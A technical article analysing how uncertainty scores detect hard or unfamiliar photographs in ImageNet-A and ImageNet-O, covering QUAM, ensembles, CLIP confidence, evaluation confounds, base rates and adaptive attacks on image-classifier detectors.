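| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 | 7.34 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 2.69 | 12.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.64 | 18.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 71.28 | 1.86 |

On each benchmark, the classifier used to filter the images scores lowest. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scores 20 points below ResNet-50 on ImageNet but beats it on ImageNet-A. CLIP leads by a wide margin on ImageNet-A but is far behind on ImageNet-Hard, where even AlexNet does better. A low score on a filtered set can therefore mean either that a model is weak or that it resembles the classifier used to filter the images.

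ImageNet-A is hard for more than one set of weights. AlexNet and VGG-16 both score below 3% on its photographs, far below their accuracy on ordinary ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues are right that networks trained on ImageNet shared many weaknesses. Comparisons between designs are less reliable, because a transformer might do better than a ResNet partly by making different mistakes from the networks used to select the photographs.

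Because of the filter, ResNet-50 misclassifies almost every photograph in ImageNet-A, so a detector that checks ResNet-50's predictions for errors should flag nearly all of them. The largest PE-core model classifies more than nine in ten of the photographs correctly, so a detector that checks its predictions should let those pass.

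## What uncertainty scores achieve on ImageNet-A

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* tested detection on ImageNet-A with a much better classifier than the ResNet-50s used to filter the photographs. Its reference model is an EfficientNet, a convolutional network with 21.5 million weights that classifies 84.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The task was to use the uncertainty of this model's predictions to tell ImageNet-A's photographs from ordinary ones, with no adversarial changes made to either. The researchers drew three separate samples of 7,000 validation images to serve as the ordinary photographs and compared each sample with ImageNet-A.

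Each method produced a set of models, and the score was the epistemic term of the reference-model measure, the average divergence from the reference model to the others. The first row of the table instead uses only the entropy of the reference model's own prediction. All figures are averages over the three samples. Chance is 0.5 for the AUROC. It is also about 0.5 for the AUPR because the two groups of photographs are nearly equal in size.

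| Score | AUROC | AUPR | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's entropy | 0.792 | 0.775 | 0.84 |
| cSG-HMC | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.78 |
| MC dropout | 0.827 | 0.831 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble of ten last layers | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of ten whole networks | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.38 |
| QUAM | 0.872 | 0.855 | 0.47 |

QUAM and the full ensemble tie on AUROC, but the ensemble has fewer false positives when catching 95% of ImageNet-A, and QUAM has the higher AUPR. At that detection rate, the ensemble wrongly flags about 2,600 of 7,000 ordinary photographs, more than a third, and QUAM flags about 3,300. Plain entropy flags about 5,900, and random selection would flag 6,650. AUPR depends more on the images with the highest scores, so the two ROC curves probably cross. QUAM is the better choice for someone who can inspect only the most suspicious images, and the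 ensemble is better for someone who has to catch nearly all of them.

The ensemble may do better at 95% detection because each of its networks computes its own features. QUAM searched only for new last layers, so it used the features the reference model extracted from the photograph. If those features are the same as a banana's, a last layer that gives another answer will also misclassify real bananas, and the penalty on training loss rules it out. The other networks in the ensemble can still give different answers when QUAM finds no plausible alternative.

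### How fair the comparison is

cSG-HMC, MC dropout, the last-layer ensemble and QUAM all kept the reference model's features and varied only the last layer. The comparison among these four is fairly clean, and QUAM leads the next best by 0.045. The last-layer ensemble did worse than entropy, as one would expect if its members all approach the same solution.

The full ensemble's results are harder to interpret because its ten ready-trained networks also differed in size. Larger EfficientNets usually take images at higher resolution, and many objects in ImageNet-A are small, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in how well the networks could detect small objects. The experiment also doesn't show how well QUAM would do if it searched over all the weights. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* suggests that fine-tuning methods that need less compute could make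 wider searches practical for large networks.

Whether QUAM or the ensemble takes less computation depends on whether the user has to train the ensemble. Training one more ensemble member takes more computation than running QUAM on all of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. But anyone can download these ten networks, and the ensemble then needs only ten predictions per photograph, while QUAM needs a new search for each one. QUAM did better than MC dropout on ImageNet-A even when both used the same small amount of computation.

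A more serious problem is that the researchers tuned QUAM on the test photographs. They tried four learning rates and four rates of increase for the penalty, and kept the combination that did best on ImageNet-O and ImageNet-A together. They then chose the temperature and the number of search steps separately for each task. They also searched over cSG-HMC's settings, but the ready-trained ensemble had nothing comparable to tune. The researchers found QUAM fairly insensitive to these choices, so the benefit from tuning was probably small, but it could easily exceed 0.002, the difference between QUAM and the ensemble. The MNIST results are cleaner evidence for the method, because the researchers tuned every method on one set of unfamiliar images, the clothing, and QUAM also came first on the three other sets.

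The reported variation between samples, at most 0.004, understates the uncertainty in these results because each sample used different ordinary images but the same ImageNet-A photographs and reference model. A different reference model could change the ranking.

The two groups of photographs also differ in their classes. The ordinary images come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including terrier breeds that few people can tell apart, whereas ImageNet-A covers 200 classes that are hard to confuse. A classifier has good reason to be uncertain about a Norwich terrier, but flagging one counts as a false alarm in this test. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this problem in their detection test on ImageNet-O by taking the ordinary images from 200 selected classes. A similar restriction here would probably raise the AUROC of plain entropy.

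Entropy, computed from a single prediction by one network, improves on chance by 0.292, which is 78% of the best method's improvement of 0.374. The extra models help most at 95% detection, where entropy is only slightly better than flagging at random.

### Finding hard photographs or finding errors

This test doesn't directly measure whether a score detects the classifier's mistakes. The reference model misclassifies 15.8% of ordinary validation images, or about 1,100 in a sample of 7,000. A good error detector should flag these, but the test counts those flags as false alarms. The reference model also probably classifies some of ImageNet-A correctly, since EfficientNet-B7, a larger network of the same family, got 38% of it right in Li and colleagues' tests. The test counts flagging these correctly classified photographs as a success.

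A perfect error detector shows how much this matters. Suppose that it gives every wrong prediction a score of 1 and every correct one a score of 0. Let $e_A$ be the classifier's error rate on ImageNet-A and $e_0$ its error rate on ordinary images. A random ImageNet-A photograph outscores a random ordinary one with probability $e_A(1-e_0)$, and ties count as half, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + e_A - e_0}{2}$$

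If the reference model got every ImageNet-A photograph wrong, a perfect error detector would have an AUROC of 0.92. If the model got 38% right, the detector's AUROC would be 0.73, lower than plain entropy's 0.79. Entropy can do better than a perfect error detector because it also tends to be higher for difficult photographs that the model gets right.

The test would be almost meaningless for this purpose with the best current models. The largest PE-core model has an error rate of 7.4% on ImageNet-A and 14.6% on ImageNet, partly because it is evaluated on fewer classes on ImageNet-A. A perfect detector of its errors would separate ImageNet-A images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

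*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* also measured how well each score separates the reference model's right and wrong predictions on ordinary validation images. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.867 and QUAM 0.904, while the other methods had AUROCs between 0.657 and 0.796. The full ensemble, which had the highest AUROC on ImageNet-A, reached only 0.780 here, and its AUPR was about 0.30, compared with 0.63 for entropy. One likely reason is that the ensemble's score rises when one of its smaller networks misclassifies an image that the reference model classified correctly.

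The results for selective prediction follow the same pattern. Here the model answers a growing share of the images, starting with those it is least uncertain about. Its accuracy, averaged over these shares, is 0.969 with QUAM's score, 0.958 with entropy and 0.950 with the full ensemble. At this error rate, a perfect ordering would give 0.987 and a random one 0.842, so QUAM closes more than a third of the gap between entropy and a perfect ordering. Hofman and colleagues likewise found a single ordinary network hard to beat at this task in their 2026 benchmark. Their main results for unfamiliar images use four other collections, so they don't establish how the methods would rank on ImageNet-A.

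QUAM also improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, although it wasn't designed to. Expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On ordinary validation images, this error was 0.159 for the reference model, 0.194 for the ensemble and 0.096 for the weighted average of the models that QUAM found. These figures don't measure calibration on ImageNet-A.

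### ImageNet-O is harder to detect

The same methods did considerably worse on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The comparison again used three samples of ordinary images, this time with 2,000 in each.

| Score | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's entropy | 0.626 | 0.95 |
| cSG-HMC | 0.677 | 0.87 |
| MC dropout | 0.680 | 0.97 |
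| Ensemble of ten last layers | 0.562 | 0.92 |
| Ensemble of ten whole networks | 0.709 | 0.78 |
| QUAM | 0.753 | 0.77 |

At 95% detection, a detector that flags images at random also flags 95% of ordinary images. Entropy does no better, and MC dropout does slightly worse. QUAM does best of the three, but it still flags three in four ordinary images.

The AUROC of the reference model's entropy is 0.166 lower on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. The selection rules explain much of this gap, since only ImageNet-O's filter removed the photographs that a confidence score would have flagged. Other networks trained on ImageNet tend to be confident about many of the photographs left in ImageNet-O.

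If the filter removed the errors that a single prediction can reveal, extra models should help more on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. QUAM fits this pattern, improving on entropy by 0.127 on ImageNet-O and by 0.080 on ImageNet-A, but the full ensemble gains about 0.08 on both. Part of QUAM's larger gain on ImageNet-O may come from tuning, since its temperature was ten times higher there.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried several alternatives to the largest class probability on ImageNet-O, with little success. For a ResNet-50, adding a branch trained to output the network's confidence lowered the AUPR from 16.2% to 14.3%, and also training the network to recognise rotated images left the AUPR unchanged. Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability was slightly worse on average across more than ten models. Better classifiers helped more, and DeiT-base reached 24.8%.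 These figures are not comparable with QUAM's AUPR of about 0.73 on ImageNet-O, because QUAM's test had equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images, which makes the chance level 0.5.

### A test with TinyImageNet as the ordinary data

Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport*, report similar AUROCs on ImageNet-A from a rather different test. They trained groups of four ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images from 200 ImageNet classes, and used its images as the ordinary data.

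Three of the scores follow the terminology of *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024), which derives uncertainty measures from a model's expected loss. With the logarithmic loss, the Bayes risk is the average entropy of the networks' predictions and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk is the average KL divergence between pairs of networks and represents epistemic uncertainty. The total risk is the sum of the two. The fourth score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

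Kotelevskii and colleagues then combined the four scores into one. They treated each image's scores as a point in four dimensions and mapped the points for ordinary images onto a simple reference set. They computed this mapping with optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another while moving the points as little as possible overall. A new image's combined score is the distance of its mapped point from the origin. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

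| Score | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-O | Errors on TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.846 | 0.754 | 0.851 |
| Bayes risk | 0.835 | 0.724 | 0.845 |
| Excess risk | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.813 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.441 | 0.513 | 0.417 |
| All four combined | 0.847 | 0.760 | 0.847 |

On ImageNet-A, the combined score is no better than total risk alone, given that results vary by about 0.002 between groups of networks. Its benefit is that including the Mahalanobis distance, which does worse than chance, doesn't lower its performance. The Mahalanobis distance also fails to find errors on TinyImageNet itself, so the problem isn't specific to ImageNet-A. The distance worked well when the ordinary data were CIFAR-10, with AUROCs above 0.9.

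These figures measure something slightly different from QUAM's. Fewer than half of ImageNet-A's 200 classes are also in TinyImageNet. Lemons, koalas and school buses are in both, but porcupines and vultures are only in ImageNet-A. These ResNet-18s were trained on TinyImageNet, so they can't correctly label images from the missing classes, which make up most of ImageNet-A. The photographs also come from different websites and presumably had to be shrunk a lot, which makes small objects harder still to see. The AUROC therefore reflects both new-class detection and shift detection, and it doesn't show how much each contributes.

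The Bayes risk, which ignores disagreement between networks, had a clearly higher AUROC on ImageNet-A than the excess risk, which measures it. In the EfficientNet test, however, the ensemble's disagreement did better than the entropy of a single network. The difference could come from the ensembles, since four networks of the same design would tend to disagree less than ten of different sizes. It could also come from the baseline, because the Bayes risk averages the entropy of four networks instead of using one. Neither experiment supports a general rule that epistemic uncertainty is the right kind for detecting these photographs.

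The choice of loss function also affected the epistemic score much more than the others. For another version of the excess risk, the AUROC on ImageNet-A was 0.772 with the logarithmic loss and 0.651 with the Brier loss. For total and aleatoric uncertainty, the two losses differed by less than 0.01. The Brier version of the epistemic score probably did worse because, like summed variance on ImageNet, it misses disagreement about small probabilities.

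### Separating right from wrong answers within ImageNet-A

A different kind of test uses only ImageNet-A and asks whether a model is less confident about the photographs it gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this in two ways when they introduced the dataset. One was a calibration error. If $c$ is the confidence of a prediction, $\bar c$ the average confidence and $a$ the accuracy, it satisfies

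$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c) - c)^2\big]} \;\ge\; |\bar c - a|$$

The inequality holds because a root mean square is never smaller than the size of the mean. It matters a lot on ImageNet-A, where the filter pushed the accuracy of typical classifiers close to zero. A ResNeXt-101 that gets 5.85% of the photographs right would have a calibration error of at least 0.44 if its average confidence were 50%. To get a low error, it would need low confidence on nearly every photograph. For these classifiers, the measure therefore depends heavily on overall confidence, and a network could score well even if it were no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

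Their other measure was selective accuracy, the accuracy on the classifier's most confident predictions, averaged over every share of the photographs it might answer. They used both measures to study the effect of model size and of squeeze-and-excitation, a component that adjusts how strongly a network weighs each of its feature channels. The number of correct answers also limits selective accuracy. A classifier with accuracy $a$ that ranks all its correct answers above its wrong ones averages $a(1 - \ln a)$, which is only 22% for that ResNeXt-101. This makes it difficult to compare the uncertainty estimates of networks with different accuracies.

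The test is more informative for models that get about half of ImageNet-A right. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, tested CLIP ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP, which classified 50.08% of the photographs correctly. Its largest class probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.810 on ordinary ImageNet. Entropy did slightly worse on both, at 0.755 and 0.783. CLIP's confidence therefore predicts its errors nearly as well on ImageNet-A as on ordinary ImageNet, although it makes many more errors on ImageNet-A.

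CLIP's largest probability is still a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correct answers also accepted 77% of the wrong ones. Accuracy on the accepted photographs would then be about 55%, only slightly better than the 50% without a detector. A stricter threshold helps more. When CLIP answers only the photographs with the highest probabilities, its error rate, averaged over every share of photographs it could answer, was 29%. Choosing the photographs at random would give 50%, and ranking them perfectly would give 15%.

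Scores designed to find out-of-distribution images did worse at this task. The largest logit, for example, had an AUROC of 0.642 on ImageNet-A. CLIP's logits are similarities between the image and the class descriptions. The largest one measures how well the best description fits, but not whether another fits almost as well, which is often a sign of a mistake.

Dong and colleagues improved on CLIP's confidence by combining it with a similarity score from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. After CLIP chooses a class, their method uses DINOv2's features to compare the photograph with an average of example images from that class, then adds the similarity to CLIP's probability. If CLIP labels a dog "seaplane", the photograph should look little like the example seaplanes, and the combined score will be low. On ImageNet-A, this raised the AUROC to 0.792 and lowered the share of wrong answers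 let through to 70%.

The comparison favours the new method because its labelled examples came from ImageNet-A itself. By default, it used 16 photographs per class, out of an average of about 37, and Dong and colleagues tested it on the rest. A real user wouldn't have labelled examples of the photographs that cause trouble. The researchers also tried examples from ordinary ImageNet and report that their method still did best overall across several variants of the dataset.

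When Dong and colleagues let the example images influence the classification as well, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 50.1% to 53.0%, but the AUROC for finding errors fell to 0.759, below that of CLIP's own confidence. They suggest that when accuracy improves, the remaining errors can look more like correct but difficult answers. The error rate averaged over all shares of photographs answered still fell, from 27.4% to 26.6%, so the more accurate system was more useful despite its lower AUROC.

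Some models now classify more than 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, far more than CLIP ViT-B/16 does, but nobody seems to have published comparable detection results for them. Such results would be hard to interpret because many of these models' apparent errors could be correct answers on mislabeled images, and a detector that correctly accepted those answers would get a lower score.

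## What a detection AUROC does and does not show about robustness

The AUROC on ImageNet-A is an average over pairs, each made up of one ImageNet-A photograph and one ordinary one. The classifier can be right or wrong about either photograph, which gives four kinds of pair. As before, let $e_A$ be the classifier's error rate on ImageNet-A and $e_0$ its error rate on ordinary images. Let $A_{wr}$ be the AUROC over pairs in which the classifier is wrong about the ImageNet-A photograph and right about the ordinary one, and name the other three in the same order. Then

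$$\text{AUROC} = e_A(1-e_0)A_{wr} + e_A e_0 A_{ww} + (1-e_A)(1-e_0)A_{rr} + (1-e_A)e_0 A_{rw}$$

The factor in front of each term is the share of pairs of that kind, so the formula is exact.

### Two scores with the same AUROC

The table applies the formula to three invented scores for a hypothetical classifier that misclassifies 60% of ImageNet-A images and 16% of ordinary images. The mixed score responds to both errors and unfamiliar photographs. The source score tends to be higher for ImageNet-A photographs, by the same margin whether the classifier is right or wrong. The perfect error detector gives every wrong prediction a 1 and every right one a 0.

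| ImageNet-A photograph | Ordinary photograph | Share of pairs | Mixed score | Source score | Perfect error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 50.4% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.6% | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Right | Right | 33.6% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong | 6.4% | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The mixed score and the source score get the same result because the test never compares two photographs from the same collection. Among ordinary photographs alone, the source score finds errors no better than chance. The mixed score might plausibly have an AUROC of 0.85 for that task and 0.78 for finding errors within ImageNet-A. If so, its AUROC for finding errors in a pool with equal numbers from both collections would be 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the source score.

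The total also gives little information about any one kind of pair. With these error rates, a total of 0.78 is arithmetically compatible with any value from 0.56 to 1 for the pairs in the first row, which matter most to someone looking for errors.

In the last row, the test penalises a good error detector for giving the ordinary photograph the higher score. A score can therefore get a better result by being worse at finding errors. If the mixed score did not distinguish ordinary errors from ordinary correct answers, its AUROC would rise to 0.92 in the second row and 0.70 in the fourth, and the total would rise from 0.78 to 0.83.

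Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, compared nine detectors on 13 network designs. They concluded that newer detectors improved on earlier benchmarks only because these detectors stopped flagging ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. The newer detectors were hardly better at recognising new classes, and none was better at finding errors than simply using the largest class probability.

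In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, the ensemble of ten whole networks had the highest AUROC on ImageNet-A but did worse than plain entropy at detecting the reference model's errors.

### Different websites and different classes

Even a pair from the first row of the table doesn't isolate the effect of an error. The two photographs come from different sources, so they can also differ in framing, resolution and object size, and any of these may affect the score.

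Yang and colleagues built a dataset to measure this kind of effect. They chose 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the usual 1,000, all from ImageNet's larger parent collection so that the source stayed the same. They compared these with ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of known classes, and grouped the images in both sets by their distance from the nearest ordinary ImageNet image, as measured by a separate network. At similar distances, the newer detectors reacted more strongly to a known class in an unfamiliar style than to a new class in a familiar style. They did so even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the classes.

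One of their examples is close to what happens in ImageNet-A. Zooming in or out on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's prediction unchanged but made two of the detectors rate the image as much less familiar. Objects in ImageNet-A are often small, so a detector could flag many of its photographs because of the object's size, whatever the classifier predicts.

The easier photographs that the ImageNet-A filter rejected are a better comparison group. They include 72,488 photographs of dragonflies, which come from the same website as the ImageNet-A dragonflies and were taken under similar conditions. A score that separates the two groups of dragonflies therefore reflects difficulty rather than the website. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

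The mismatch between ImageNet-A's 200 classes and the full 1,000 is easier to fix. ImageNet's validation set has 10,000 images of the 200 shared classes, and each ordinary sample in the QUAM test has 7,000 images, so the samples could be limited to those classes without making them smaller. One could also measure the AUROC for separating ordinary images of the 200 classes from ordinary images of the other 800. Any value other than 0.5 would come from the choice of classes alone.

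Of the two confounds, unfamiliar sources probably make ImageNet-A easier to detect, while confusable classes among the ordinary images probably make it harder. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel, and their relative size could differ between uncertainty scores, which would affect the scores' rankings as well as their AUROC values.

### When hard photographs are rare

The QUAM test has about as many ImageNet-A photographs as ordinary ones, whereas most systems would meet such photographs much less often. If a share $\pi$ of the incoming images is hard, and the detector flags a share $d$ of these and a share $f$ of the others, then the share of alarms that are right is

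$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The full ensemble flags about 38% of ordinary photographs when its threshold is set to catch 95% of ImageNet-A. If 1% of 10,000 images are as hard as ImageNet-A, the detector flags 95 of the 100 hard images and 3,762 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so about 2.5% of its alarms are correct. If 10% of the images were hard, 22% of its alarms would be correct, and if half were hard, 71% would be. The AUROC is the same in all three cases.

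In this example, only 5 of the 6,143 images that the detector lets through are hard, or 0.08%, compared with 1% of the stream. But the detector flags 39% of all the images, and a person has to inspect them. For half of the flagged images to be hard, the false positive rate would have to fall from 38% to about 1%.

Most errors in such a stream are on ordinary images. With the error rates from the table, the classifier gets 1,584 ordinary images wrong and 60 hard ones, a ratio of about 26 to 1. Catching errors therefore depends almost entirely on how the score ranks ordinary photographs against each other, which the ImageNet-A test doesn't measure.

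### An average over past failures

A detection rate on a fixed set is an average over images that somebody has already collected. An attacker needs only one image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are images that the classifier misclassifies and $\tau$ is the threshold, the two quantities are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i) > \tau\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{\delta}\, \mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i+\delta) > \tau\big]$$

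where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over all changes within the attacker's limit that leave the prediction wrong. An image counts towards the second average only if every such version of it sets off the alarm. Making no change at all is one of the attacker's options, so the second average can't be larger than the first. A good result on a fixed set is therefore compatible with any result under attack, including zero.

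Collecting more photographs can't close this gap, because each photograph has too many altered versions. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 4/255 lets each of the 150,528 values take nine levels, which gives more than $10^{143{,}000}$ images. If a detector caught all 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, ordinary statistics would put its miss rate below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to photographs gathered in the same way, not to altered versions of them, which an attacker chooses because the detector misses them. ImageNet-A also isn't a random sample of natural failures, since its makers capped each kind of confusion and then selected photographs by hand.

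An attacker could get past a detector with good average performance without changing a pixel. A threshold that catches 95% of ImageNet-A misses 375 of its 7,500 photographs. An attacker who finds out which ones it misses can repeatedly submit those that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker who can't find out can submit 50 photographs at random and have a 92% chance that at least one gets through, although the alarms, about 47 of them, might reveal the attack.

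The QUAM test used unaltered images, so it is unknown how well the method would withstand an adaptive attack. On ImageNet, QUAM searches for contradicting models by changing only the last layer. An attacker might therefore only need to alter a photograph until its features matched those of a typical banana, which would leave the search no plausible contradiction to find. This would avoid computing gradients through the whole search, which would take a lot of computation. The shortcut is only a conjecture, but the results of adaptive attacks on other detectors, including LiBRe, give little reason to expect QUAM to withstand one.

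### Networks that are robust in one sense only

The word "robust" can mean that a network keeps its prediction when an attacker makes small changes to an image, or that it classifies unusual scenes correctly. Training for one doesn't guarantee the other. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained adversarially, and it classified 1.68% of ImageNet-A correctly (126 photographs), compared with 2.17% (163) for their ordinary ResNet-50. The comparison has only one network of each kind and few correct answers, so the gap is too small to show that adversarial training does harm, but there is no sign that it helps.

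Part of the explanation may be that adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. This is still true of much better networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers whose accuracy is 50% to 84% on unaltered images and 26% to 64% under a standard set of attacks with a limit of 4/255. Those that can be directly matched with an ordinary network of the same design are 8.5 to 20 points less accurate than it on unaltered images.

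*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these robust classifiers outside the small region that adversarial training protects. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the input of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes, until two of the classifiers confidently disagreed about the picture, with one labelling it "lion", for example, and the other "race car". This produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

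Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures aimed at it, which is about chance. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't simply ambiguous. The design guarantees that the average over all four classifiers is 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and exactly one of them agrees with any given person. One classifier could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did.

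This restriction doesn't apply to the results on pictures aimed at other classifiers, where the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. A further 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relation between a classifier's accuracy under attack and its agreement with people.

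The drop from about two thirds to one half also matters for fixed benchmarks, because pictures aimed at other classifiers did not reveal failures that appeared when the search targeted the classifier itself. ImageNet-A came from a search aimed at ResNet-50, so for any other classifier it resembles the easier of these two tests. An ensemble of two of these classifiers would disagree strongly about a picture aimed at the pair, and a score based on mutual information would flag it, while a user with only one of them would usually see a confident prediction. But an attacker who knew about both classifiers would look for a picture that fooled both in the same way.

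### What ImageNet-A is good for

ImageNet-A is still a reasonable benchmark, because its photographs are real and people who know the classes can identify about nine in ten of them. Earlier tests of out-of-distribution detection often used images that look nothing like photographs of objects, such as synthetic blobs and close-ups of textures. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that simple image statistics are enough to recognise some of these. A score that does well on ImageNet-A at least does so on pictures that a user might submit.

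The errors also transfer to other networks, which was not guaranteed. When researchers filtered language datasets in a similar way, BERT's errors did not reliably transfer to the weaker GPT-1. The ImageNet-A paper also cites a study in which most small-perturbation attacks transferred only within one family of image classifiers. By contrast, DenseNet-121, a network with a different design, classified only 2.16% of ImageNet-A correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 first trained to recognise places instead of objects, hoping it would make different mistakes, and it scored 1.56%.

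Many systems face no attacker. A program that sorts wildlife photographs will encounter odd angles, clutter and half-hidden animals, but nobody chooses the pictures to defeat it. For such a system, average detection performance over natural failures is closer to what the user needs than worst-case performance, although the average should be taken over that system's own failures.

An evaluation on a fixed set of images, unlike one under attack, also doesn't depend on the quality of the attack. Feng and colleagues found, for example, that faulty attack code had made several Bayesian networks look robust. Two groups that use the same ImageNet-A photographs and reference model can compare their scores without having to trust each other's attack.

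### Testing the decision that a score supports

Researchers often use a detection AUROC as evidence about a method's epistemic uncertainty in general. Hofman and colleagues, whose *probly* benchmark includes such a test, describe the intuition that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for inputs from a distribution absent from the training data, because these inputs are the clearest case of ignorance.

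*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects this use of the test. It trains classifiers on images with imprecise labels and measures how much the possible labels leave the prediction open. It reports out-of-distribution detection results only in an appendix, arguing that the task tests where an input came from, which need not be related to how well the labels determine the answer. The argument builds on Li, Lu and colleagues, who found that the mismatch persists with larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

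Paplhám and colleagues give a positive account of what a score should measure. They consider a classifier that may decline to answer, and a user who wants it to answer as often as possible while keeping two quantities low. One is the expected loss on the images it answers, and the other is regret, the avoidable part of that loss. Let $A(x)$ be the unavoidable loss on image $x$ and $E(x)$ the regret. They prove that, under mild conditions, the best rule is to answer when

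$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. If the user cares only about the total loss, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and both parts count equally. If the user cares only about avoidable loss, $\lambda$ is 1 and only the regret counts. The right mixture depends on what the user wants, so no single score can be the best measure of uncertainty for everyone.

A method that estimates the two parts separately could in principle serve all these users, but the estimates aren't good enough yet. On the two datasets where the choice of mixture clearly mattered, the best combination of a typical method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its better single estimate. On most of the other datasets, images with high regret also had high total loss, so those datasets were a poor test of whether separate estimates help. Nobody can measure regret on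 ImageNet-A, because it has only one official label per photograph.

Another proposal tests errors and outliers together. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give the classifier two scores, one for whether the image is familiar and one for whether the prediction is likely to be right. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. If $T$ is the number of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, then

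$$\text{precision} = \frac{T}{\text{all accepted images}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{T}{\text{all familiar images}}$$

Their measure, DS-F1, is the highest harmonic mean of precision and recall over all pairs of thresholds. A companion measure, DS-AURC, is the fraction of accepted predictions that are wrong or made on outliers, averaged over every fraction of familiar images the system might accept.

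Testing outlier detection and error ranking separately can mislead. In one comparison, two networks were trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, one with CutMix and the other with ordinary training. The CutMix network was better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers but worse at ranking its own errors on familiar images, so the two tests favour different networks. Both joint measures favoured the network with ordinary training.

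Two scores helped mainly when the outliers were very unlike the training images. For an ImageNet classifier, adding a Mahalanobis distance to the largest class probability lowered the DS-AURC by 21% for such outliers, but by only 6% for outliers that resembled the training images. The joint measures also favor using two scores, because they pick the best thresholds on the test images and the system can ignore a second score that doesn't help. In a fairer trial, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using one kind of outlier and tested them on another. The harmonic mean was then 26.0% with two scores and 24.9% with the better single score, while thresholds chosen on the test images would have given 31.9%.

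The framework counts every accepted outlier as a failure, which makes sense for an object from an unknown class. ImageNet-A's photographs show objects from known classes, so before the framework can be used on them, it needs to count correct answers as successes.

### What a more informative report would contain

Anyone who has computed an AUROC on ImageNet-A could provide most of the missing information without new experiments, because they already have a score for every photograph and can check whether the reference model classified it correctly. They could report the model's error rate on both collections, the AUROC for each of the four kinds of pair, and the AUROC for finding errors within each collection. With the error rates in the example above, the smallest of the four groups would contain 1,120 photographs, enough for fairly precise estimates.

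The ordinary images should come from the same 200 classes, ideally with a second comparison group of easier photographs from the same websites. Researchers should tune every method on other images and repeat the test with several reference models, including a recent one.

A user also needs to know how the detector performs at a particular threshold. Researchers could set the threshold on a separate sample of ordinary images, then report the share of predictions flagged, the error rate among those that pass, and the share of flags that are correct if hard photographs make up 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the stream. Every comparison should include the entropy of the reference model's own prediction, because it requires no extra models.

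A claim about robustness to attackers requires a separate experiment. The attack should use full knowledge of the detector to change the predicted label and lower the uncertainty score, with the detection threshold fixed at the value set on clean images. The paper should report the share of images for which the attack finds a version that is both misclassified and unflagged, at several perturbation limits, including one large enough that a sound attack should always succeed. Without this experiment, "detection of naturally hard photographs" would describe a paper's ImageNet-A result more accurately than "adversarial example detection".
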